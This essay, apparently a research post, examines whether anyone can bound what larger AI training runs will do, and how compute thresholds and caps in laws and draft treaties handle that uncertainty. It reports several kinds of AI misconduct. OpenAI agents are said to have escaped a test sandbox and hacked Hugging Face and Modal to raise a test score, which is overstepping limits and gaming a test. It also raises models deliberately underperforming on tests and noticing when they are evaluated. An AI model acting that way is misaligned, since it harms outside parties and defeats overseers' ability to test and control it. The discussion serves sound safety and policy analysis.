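By the original Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.246 nats above the floor, so an ideal judge would need about 19 tokens (4.6 / 0.246) to detect the model. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, a model would have to reduce that gap to 0.00046 nats.

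The Chinchilla formula can then give the training run that reaches this gap with the least compute. With the original constants, that run trains a model with 3.2 × 10^18 parameters on 1.5 × 10^22 tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. To supply that much text, each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would have had to write about 150 billion tokens.

Human judges are not ideal, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a factor for how much more text a real judge needs than an ideal one. If a person needs fifty times as much text, the model's gap can be fifty times as large. With the original constants, compute is inversely proportional to the gap raised to the power of 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5. A gap fifty times as large therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor of 50^6.5, or about eleven orders of magnitude. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected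 in 2024, the power is about 5.6 and the reduction is smaller.

| Constants | Ideal judge | Judge who needs 50 times as much text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 11.1 orders of magnitude |
| Corrected (2024) | 9 × 10^37 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP | 9.5 orders of magnitude |

The results therefore depend heavily on the constants and on how certain the judge has to be. Correcting the constants alone changes the first figure by a factor of about 3,000. If the judge needs only 90 per cent certainty instead of 99, it stops reading sooner, so the model has to be better to keep the judge undecided for 10,000 tokens. With the original constants, that requires about 120 times as much compute.

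Uncertainty about the floor is an even bigger problem. The calculation depends on a gap of 0.00046 nats above the entropy of text, but the corrected estimate of that entropy has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about 65 times as large. Even the gap for the weaker judge, 0.023 nats, is smaller than that error. The calculation also assumes that the formula will hold for runs many orders of magnitude larger than any it was fitted to.

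If someone solved all these problems and showed that 10^30 FLOP is enough, the result would be an upper bound on the compute that human-level work requires. To establish a limit on a model's ability, we would need a lower bound, which is a proof that less than some amount of compute is not enough. Imitation cannot provide that proof, because a model can do a person's work without writing like a person. A judge can immediately recognise a pocket calculator by its speed and accuracy, yet it does arithmetic better than any human. Similarly, a model that solved open problems in mathematics but wrote in an odd style would fail the test.

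### What one pass cannot compute

Computer scientists have proved limits on what transformers can compute. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers that must answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps. They proved that such a model, with a fixed number of layers and realistic limits on numerical precision, can compute only what certain shallow circuits can. These circuits may grow wider as the input gets longer, but the number of steps they carry out in sequence stays the same.

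Some simple tasks appear to need more steps in sequence. One is finding the final order of five different cups in a row after following a long list of instructions to swap pairs of them. Complexity theorists have long believed that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for lists of every length. If they are right, no fixed transformer can do it in one pass either, however its developers trained it.

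The difficulty disappears if the model can write down the order after each swap, because the number of steps can then grow with the length of the list. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the input's length, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P. A ceiling based on what a model can do in its first word would therefore have stopped holding once developers taught models to reason at length.

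Even for a single pass, the theorem applies only as inputs grow without end, so it doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail. A model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten such rounds. If each round used two layers, twenty layers would be enough, and large models have many more than that.

Once a model has learned to write out its reasoning, the limits that remain apply to every computer and to people as well. They are also limits on solving every case of a problem exactly. For example, theorists believe no efficient program can decide who wins from every position of Hex on boards of every size. But Jones's programs learned to play perfectly on small boards with modest amounts of compute. Similarly, someone breaking into a computer network needs a way into that one network, not a general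 method that works on all possible networks.

None of these proofs involves training compute. They describe what a design could do with the best possible parameters, but not whether any affordable training run would find them.

### Physical limits

Physics limits how many operations an ordinary computer can perform with a given amount of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer discovered that erasing one bit of information uses at least a certain small amount of energy, and ordinary chips erase bits whenever they calculate. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 standard operations per second. At the same efficiency, a data centre that draws a billion watts could perform 3.5 × 10^29 per second, or about 3 × 10^36 in a hundred days. That is two billion times the 1.5 × 10^27 that Vladimir Nesov guesses for Anthropic's next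 pretraining run, so the limit is far too high to restrict any run that developers are now considering. In principle, a computer could avoid the limit by calculating in a way that erases very few bits.

Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree about how close the brain comes to this limit. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, and took this as a sign that machines could do much better. Cannell replied that this comparison treats a synapse as a simple switch, and that the brain is close to the best that conventional computing can achieve. Commenters on Cannell's essay pointed out that AI does not need to be more efficient than the brain to outperform it. An airliner may use more energy than a bird, but it can carry hundreds of people across an ocean. Similarly, a company that wants more thinking than one brain provides can build a machine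 the size of a factory. Cannell does not dispute that AI can surpass people.

A physical limit on operations implies a limit on ability only if there is also a limit on how much ability each operation can produce, and no such limit can hold for training compute under every method. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion with hardly any training in the modern sense. Engineers designed the program and a computer tuned some of its settings on thousands of master games, but most of its strength came from searching through positions during play. Someone who copies the parameters of a finished model gets all its abilities without doing any training. A proof that a given amount of training is too little for some ability would therefore have to assume something about how developers obtain their programs, and researchers' knowledge of that comes from the methods in use today.

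## From not knowing to caution

The evidence on scaling, brains and physics does not give developers a bound on what a much larger model could do. That alone is no reason to stop, since nobody could state the limits of the first aeroplanes in advance either, and people learned them by building and flying the planes. Writers who want developers to hold back from large training runs therefore also argue that the harm they fear would be irreversible, that it might arrive before anyone could react, and that the developer has to show it will not happen.

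### From the pause letter to the book

The best-known early version of the argument is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and signed by almost 32,000 people. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs would not. They did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. They described the leading models as unpredictable black boxes with emergent capabilities, and argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they have good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write protocols to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not define "more powerful than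 GPT-4", and because OpenAI had not disclosed that model's training compute, other developers could not easily tell which training runs the pause covered.

A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in Time magazine why he had not signed. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he argued that the important thresholds may not be obvious, that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when, and that a lab might cross a critical line without noticing. He wanted a worldwide ceiling on the compute anyone may use for training, with no exception for governments or armies, to be lowered as methods improve.

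Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that ignorance about the risks is a reason to set the limit low. In Bensinger's view, the field mostly doesn't know where the risks begin, and too small a safety margin could mean human extinction. Bensinger offered the low limit as a starting point, accepted that people can reasonably disagree about how risk grows with training resources, and expected the limit to fall over time.

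Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at the institute, developed the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "Nobody knows what the point of no return is", they write, in a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. In an entry of the book's online supplement, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they consider a limit of eight unmonitored H100s, a leading AI chip of 2024. It would stop a few people from pursuing interesting projects, they argue, but few individuals would notice, because nine of these chips cost at least $270,000. They believe that setting the limit too high would kill everyone, and conclude that humanity shouldn't spend effort finding out exactly how large a computing centre can safely be. The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider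 review*, who admits to little technical competence, was unsure about other parts of the book but found the argument from the unknown threshold persuasive.

People inside the AI companies made a milder version of the argument in an open letter in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories include senior executives, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the text. The signatories write that it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress, and that capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development in case that becomes necessary, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.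 Preparing to slow down requires much less sacrifice than slowing down, so they can make this request without settling how likely the danger is.

### The added premises

Irreversible harm differs from other harm because nobody can learn from the mistake. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi at a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but a sane passenger would decline because there is a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the taxi. The choice is less clear for AI, where the benefits of going ahead may be worth far more than five minutes.

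The premise about speed matters because, if harm built up slowly, developers could train a larger model, watch what it did and switch it off. Yudkowsky has long argued that a model might improve itself enormously within days or hours, perhaps while still in training, so that people would get only one try. Jacob Cannell, who thinks such a jump is possible but unlikely, responded with a calculation in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). To become much more capable, a model would have to design and train a successor, and training takes compute. Cannell put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million. At 10^15 operations per second each, a million chips perform about 10^26 operations in a day. If a human-level model takes 10^26 operations to train and the next level up takes ten times as many, even a model that seized all of those chips would need more than a week to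 train its successor.

Cannell's figure is as close to a bound as anything in this debate, though it limits speed rather than ability. It depends on Cannell's view that researchers have already found the main principles of learning, and that a sudden leap to a far more efficient training method is therefore unlikely. A method a hundred times as efficient would cut ten days to less than two and a half hours. The figure also depends on how much compute a human-level model takes. If it takes only 10^24 operations, which Cannell also considers possible, three levels might fit into a week.

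The premise about the burden of proof determines which side prevails when the evidence is inconclusive. The maker of a new drug must show that it is safe before selling it, whereas the maker of a new computer game may sell it until someone shows that it is harmful. The 2023 letter treats large models like drugs. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reprints a later statement from the Future of Life Institute that does the same and now has more than 134,000 signatures. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

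The lack of a known limit on a model's abilities is enough to justify caution if the developer has to prove the model safe. It isn't enough if the critic has to prove the model dangerous, because the critic can't identify the dangerous level either. Anyone who places the burden of proof on one side therefore has to give reasons, usually that the harm would be fast and irreversible.

### One chance in eight

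An invented example shows how much caution follows from ignorance alone. Suppose that today's largest training runs use 10^26 FLOP and that a model becomes dangerous at some amount of training compute between 10^26 and 10^34. Someone with no idea where the dangerous level lies might think it equally likely to fall in any of the eight tenfold steps in this range. The next tenfold increase would then have a one-in-eight chance of reaching it. If the range extends to 10^41, Cotra's figure for all of evolution, there are fifteen steps and the chance is one in fifteen.

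| Upper end of the range | Tenfold steps | Chance in the next step | Chance within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 10^30 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 10^34 | 8 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 10^41 | 15 | 6.7% | 20% |

Each safe step raises the estimated risk of the next one. After four safe steps in the 10^34 case, only four remain, so the next has a one-in-four chance of reaching the danger. The risk rises because the example fixes the upper end of the range. Someone who took the safe steps as a sign that the danger is far off would raise the upper end instead.

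The choice of scale has an even larger effect. Someone who knows nothing could instead treat every operation between 10^26 and 10^34 as equally likely to be the one that crosses the line. About nine tenths of those operations lie in the last tenfold step, so the chance that the line lies in the next step falls from one in eight to about one in eleven million. Ignorance gives no reason to prefer either scale. Tenfold steps are the more sensible choice, because loss and test scores tend to improve gradually with each multiplication of compute. But choosing them for that reason relies on knowledge about scaling, not on ignorance alone.

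The answer also depends on which training methods the range refers to. Cotra's figures count operations using 2020 methods. By that count, a run of 10^26 operations today is equivalent to one of between 7 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^30. That leaves only three to five tenfold steps below 10^34 and raises the chance for the next step to between one in five and almost one in three. Keeping runs at their present size would not reduce the chance to zero. With training methods improving sixfold a year, a run of unchanged size gains more than three quarters of a tenfold step in effective compute in a year, which in the one-in-eight case means a chance of nearly 10 per cent.

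All these figures are the chances of reaching a dangerous level, assuming that one exists within the range. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance that it exists would halve the one-in-eight figure to one in sixteen. If one in ten models at that level did irreparable harm, the risk of such harm from the next step would be one in 160.

We therefore cannot get the actual risk from the example, but it does show why ignorance should not reassure us. Calling the risk of the next step negligible requires putting nearly all the probability far above present models, and ignorance is not a reason to do that.

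### Small steps with tests in between

Many developers would answer that nobody needs to know a model's limits in advance, because they can make each model somewhat larger than the last, test it, and stop when they find something dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out such a scheme for leading developers. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that labs should test their models for dangerous abilities and 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous ones.

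In the invented example, doubling the compute instead of multiplying it by ten reduces the chance of crossing the line at each step to under 4 per cent. The chance of eventually crossing it doesn't change, but a developer who takes small steps will overshoot by less and have more opportunities to notice that the line is near.

This works only if the tests reveal the danger while someone can still act. Tests can miss abilities that appear only with better tools or more attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody knows when a model will realise it has a reason to do badly on a test. Testing can also cause harm. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal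 Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

Both sides can cite this incident. The test failed in the way that sceptics of testing fear. But the harm was recoverable, the company found out, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced them to pause model training. This is how step-by-step development is supposed to work. Small steps can replace a bound if there is a wide gap between the first models that cause alarming accidents and the first that cause irreversible ones. If the gap is several doublings of compute, developers will have several warnings. Nobody has a good estimate of the gap, and the unexpected jumps in hacking ability during 2026 are a reason not to assume it is wide.

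### Scaling might disappoint

If nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do, it may do much more than the last one or only a little more. This uncertainty might seem to support neither building the model nor holding back.

The usual reply is that the two possible mistakes are not equally serious, since a training run that disappoints wastes money and electricity, while one that produces too capable a model might do permanent harm. A less obvious reply is that caution sacrifices the least in the case the objector has in mind, because if larger models would have disappointed, the world loses little by not training them.

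Caution gives up a lot if the larger model would have been both very useful and harmless. To show that holding back is a mistake, an objector has to argue that this outcome is likely, and the possibility that the model would disappoint doesn't support that argument. Recent history doesn't help much in predicting the outcome, since OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat for years before it steepened.

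### The price of waiting

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's Time article, one critic listed possible harms of a long halt, including slower progress towards longer lives, technological stagnation, and the geopolitical danger of policing other countries' chips. The critic thought the decision depended entirely on probability, and that nearly everyone would reject Yudkowsky's proposals at a risk of about 1 per cent and support them at 50 per cent or more.

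Häggström's passenger, by contrast, refuses to jump at 1 per cent. The two cases differ in what one gains by going ahead, and a rough calculation shows how much that matters. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more capable AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 1-in-13,000 risk of extinction amounts to the same number of expected deaths. If AI would somehow prevent every death, the equivalent risk would be 0.75 per cent, not far from the critic's 1 per cent. These figures count only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept delay to avoid much smaller risks.

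The calculation assumes that a year's delay removes the risk entirely. If it removes only a tenth, the risk must be ten times higher to justify the delay, which means 1 in 1,300 in the first case and 7.5 per cent in the second. So what is lost by waiting is a serious objection mainly when waiting achieves little. The signatories of the 2023 letter answered this by asking labs to spend the pause writing safety protocols, but six months was a short time for that. A single company that stops may achieve nothing if its rivals continue. Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be better off if all slowed down but each loses by slowing down alone.

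### Ability and power

The case for holding back assumes that a sufficiently capable model would have enormous effects, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They call the opposite view technological determinism and attribute it both to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. A year earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and contrasted this with the idea of AI as a superintelligent being.

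On this view, knowing the upper limit of a model's abilities matters less than it seems, because society can limit the effects of any given ability. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to be central. For example, a hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is safer regardless of what the next model can do.

The objection is strong against forecasts of sudden prosperity, because anyone who wants to sell a drug or run a railway needs other people's cooperation. It is weaker against forecasts of deliberate or accidental harm. A new poison doesn't have to pass clinical trials, and OpenAI's agents didn't need anyone's approval to break into Hugging Face. Even so, advocates of a limit have to explain how ability turns into irreversible harm despite the obstacles, and the lack of a bound on ability doesn't explain that.

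The two approaches are also easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Kapoor and colleagues concede that slowing change can provide valuable time. Altman said after the July break-in that companies may have to pace AI development so society has time to "harden" around new capabilities.

### An argument that forbids too much

In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, worried that an atomic bomb set off under water might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted he was ignorant of nuclear physics. But he argued that even the best mind lacks the imagination to foresee what may happen far into new territory, and that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was very weak. The test went ahead that July and did not start a fusion reaction in the sea.

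Bridgman's reasoning has nearly the same form as the case against large training runs, and it would have blocked a test that was safe in this respect. A strict demand for proof of safety would also forbid training runs smaller than today's, because a new method might let a small run produce a more capable model than any so far. It might even rule out banning large runs, since nobody can prove that a world without more capable AI will survive the next pandemic.

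To meet this objection, advocates of a limit have to accept less than proof of safety and give evidence of danger beyond the fact that nobody has ruled it out. They can describe how a disaster could happen and point to signs that it is close. Models already break into well-defended test networks, and several companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass people. But developers have trained many models with around 10^26 operations without an irreversible disaster, which is some reason to trust a similar run more than one a hundred times larger, at least until the methods change.

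There was another difference in Bridgman's case. The ignorance was largely his own, and specialists in nuclear physics were able to answer him.

### Why the atmosphere could not burn

Physicists had already worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. That fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion and spread around the world. During the war, Edward Teller raised this possibility with Hans Bethe, head of the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, and other colleagues, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. In 1946, a year after the first atomic test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a detailed calculation.

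The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which the air loses it. The reaction can spread only if the gain is greater than the loss. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they fly past nuclei, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The physicists knew little about how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei react every time they collide. In the related reactions that had been measured, only about one collision in sixteen produced a reaction, even at the peak.

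Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at its narrowest the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have required more than a million kilograms of nuclear material, even if all of its energy went into the air. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

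The physicists could set a bound because nitrogen nuclei cannot react more often than they collide, which gave the unknown reaction rate a maximum. Established theory gave the rate of energy loss, so they could assume the highest possible reaction rate and still find that the reaction died out. The matching unknown for AI is how much ability a training method can get from each operation. No one knows the maximum for that, so the same calculation cannot be done.

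The physicists were less certain than this suggests. Teller, Konopinski and Marvin ended by recommending further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1945 Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood gave a full answer in 1979, when they worked out what such a detonation would need. The oceans would ignite only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

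Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project, later gave a number for the risk. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a May 2025 Guardian report copied on News Sniffer, he approved the first test after calculating that the odds of runaway fusion were slightly less than one in three million. Such a small number is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if they had. That would add a risk of one in 100,000, about thirty times Compton's figure. Toby Ord and two colleagues made this general point about very small risks in 2010.

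The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he has himself calculated a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. A company that published such a number would at least have to state its assumptions. But no measured rates or laws of nature determine the inputs, so two careful teams could get 90 per cent and 1 per cent without either making an arithmetic error.

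In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell suggests testing in computer simulations as a different counterpart to the physicists' calculation. Weapons designers now test bombs this way, and Cannell calls it the main hope for making new AI systems safe. Developers would put a model into a simulated world and watch how it behaves. Cannell regrets that the world does not seem to be working towards a common standard for such tests.

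Unlike a simulated bomb, which is a set of equations and cannot explode, a simulated world for testing AI contains the real model. Developers must train that model first, so they cannot use the test to find out beforehand whether the training run is safe. The test could still keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, provided that the model cannot escape or tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's agents did escape their test environment. Simulation is therefore best seen as a way to make small steps safer, and like them, it depends on early warning.

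### The premises that carry the conclusion

The case for holding back does not depend on several claims that its advocates often make. Any very large and permanent harm would be reason enough, even if it fell short of extinction. The case also holds if general intelligence can be measured, because one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, could be enough. Even ignorance is less central than it appears. A developer whose excellent forecast put the chance of disaster at one in eight would have as much reason to stop as one who guessed the same number.

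The argument still depends on some reason to believe that the dangerous level may be near, because without one it would rule out nearly everything new. It also depends on the harm happening faster than people can notice and correct it. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Cannell is about this second premise. If accidents give enough warning, developers can take small steps and test after each one, and they lose much less that way than by stopping. If accidents don't give enough warning, it is reasonable to ask developers for evidence of safety before a training run.

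Finally, holding back has to reduce the danger, not just postpone it. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that limits on compute might not be enough, because even after a ban, people could study existing language models, learn something about how intelligence works, and invent methods efficient enough to escape any monitoring of chips. They therefore want to ban the research as well. That is a much larger demand than a limit on training runs, and our inability to bound what large models will be able to do is not enough to justify it.

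## Limits on training runs set under this uncertainty

Rules for large training runs have to set a compute threshold, even though nobody can calculate the amount at which models become dangerous. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what happens to a developer who exceeds the threshold. Some thresholds are triggers, which give the developer duties such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Others are caps, which forbid the run.

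Suppose companies train 1,000 models in a year, five of which could do serious harm, and a compute threshold picks out 20 models, including four of those five. If the threshold is a trigger for examining models, and complying costs $1 million per model, companies spend $16 million on models that needed no attention. If it is a cap, companies can't train those 16 harmless and possibly very useful models. The cap prevents four dangerous models, while the trigger only ensures that somebody examines them, and both miss the fifth. A rough threshold can therefore work tolerably well as a trigger, but it is harder to defend as a cap.

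### Laws that impose duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does.

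California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold, and must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. None of these laws requires a developer to ask permission before training.

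EU lawmakers justified counting operations by saying that compute roughly indicates a model's capabilities. When they agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, the Commission explained that it would capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American threshold of 10^26 originated in an executive order that President Biden signed two months earlier, when no released model was known to have used that much compute. Both thresholds determine which companies have to report, but neither is based on an estimate of how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous.

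### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) objects to both numbers, pointing out that none of the policies justified choosing its figure over a smaller or larger one. Hooker concludes that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because the relation between compute and ability keeps changing and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A threshold set too low gives officials more reports than they can handle, while one set too high has no practical effect.

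Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters, and Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B. These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than the parameter counts suggest, because a small model can use a lot of compute by training on more text. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B used 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon has more than 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. The comparison still supports Hooker's point, because Falcon performed worse despite using more compute.

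Hooker also argues that laws define the count too loosely, so developers can exploit the gaps. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* develops this objection, pointing out that the standard count often misses the compute used for distillation, for generating synthetic training text, and for running the models that grade outputs during reinforcement learning.

In a related criticism, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that lawmakers assumed larger pretraining runs were the route to more advanced AI just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time. Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 show no sign of this, but Caputo was right that run-time reasoning was another route, and lawmakers who watch only one route will miss progress on the other.

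Hooker proposes setting the threshold each year at a percentile of the models released, and using it together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentile keeps up with new methods without any new law. But because it is relative, a rule set at the 95th percentile would cover only the top 5 per cent of models, whether all models were harmless or all were dangerous. A developer planning a run in March also cannot know where that year's percentile will end up, unless the rule uses the previous year's.

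### The case for a first filter

The main defence of compute thresholds is that they can pick out models that deserve a closer look, even if compute doesn't measure danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute as a first filter and base decisions about safeguards on later tests. Developers have to book chips in advance, so they know roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts. Officials can check the figure against electricity bills and chip purchases without understanding the model. Very large runs are expensive, so the rule doesn't affect students and small companies.

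This answers much of Hooker's critique where thresholds are used as triggers, since the filter only has to be better than the alternatives. Tests of ability are more informative, but they come after training, and testing every small model would cost far more than it was worth. The defence is weakest for dangerous models that stay under the threshold, because officials don't examine them more closely, and the share of capable models under the threshold grows as methods improve.

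Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 already took fewer operations to train than the American threshold of 10^26, so SB 53 did not require a report on each of them. Anthropic called that year for lowering the threshold to 10^25. This would bring such models back under the law, while the heavier duties would still apply only to companies with large revenues. But the change would help only for a limited time, because if methods improve sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months.

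### A cap below existing models

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft international agreement with much lower limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would remain legal but be monitored. The cap would allow a training run the size of Chinchilla's, which used 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but not one the size of GPT-4's, which outsiders estimate used twenty times the cap. People could keep using existing models.

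The cap forbids runs of a size that developers have completed many times without disaster. The drafters set it this low because they do not know where the danger begins and because each operation achieves more every year. GPT-4 dates from 2022. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, a run of 10^24 operations in late 2026 would match a run of about 8 × 10^25 with 2022 methods, or four times GPT-4's estimated compute. At sixfold a year, it would match about 65 times GPT-4's compute. Small runs may not get all of this gain, but even a cap this low may permit a model better than GPT-4.

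The separate limit on further training covers the opposite case, in which a developer improves a large existing model with reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a company could make a model much more capable without any new pretraining.

The draft assigns a technical body to revise the thresholds as methods change. It also bans research that would make training more efficient, because otherwise the body would have to keep lowering the cap.

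### Watching the computing centres

Enforcing a cap requires inspectors, and most inspection plans are based on the assumption that dangerous training needs enormous computing centres. The table shows what runs of different sizes need if each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
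|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 11,600 | 16 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 1,160 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 116 | 160 kilowatts |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 or 2 | about 2 kilowatts |

A run of 10^26 operations is hard to hide, although many ordinary data centres draw as much power. A run of 10^24 draws about as much power as 130 American homes. If training a leading model takes fewer than 10^26 operations, and fewer each year, inspectors who look only for giant buildings will soon miss such runs.

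The draft agreement therefore relies on tracking chips. It would allow clusters equivalent to at most 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so they could hardly exceed the cap. But they could perform 10^22 operations in a week, so a small group could carry out runs that should be monitored under the agreement.

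Large clusters still matter because frontier developers also need them to run experiments and produce training text. An inspector who totals a company's compute would see this activity even if no single training run passed 10^26 operations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee the companies' AI agents.

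In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman goes further, arguing that it is crucial to limit AI research as well as training runs. Stein-Perlman's preferred tool is a cap on compute. If the cap covered a company's experiments as well as its training runs, it would slow the discovery of new methods. It would do less to slow copying, because a company that already has another developer's method, or answers from that developer's model, needs few experiments and may need only a modest cluster.

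### Common limits based on loss

The same number of operations produces better models each year, so one could limit a result of training instead of compute. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit.

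In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki expects today's main methods of auditing models to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. On this view, a loss of 0.70 would be a sensible limit even though nobody knows what a model at that loss could do, because developers would also be losing their means of finding out.

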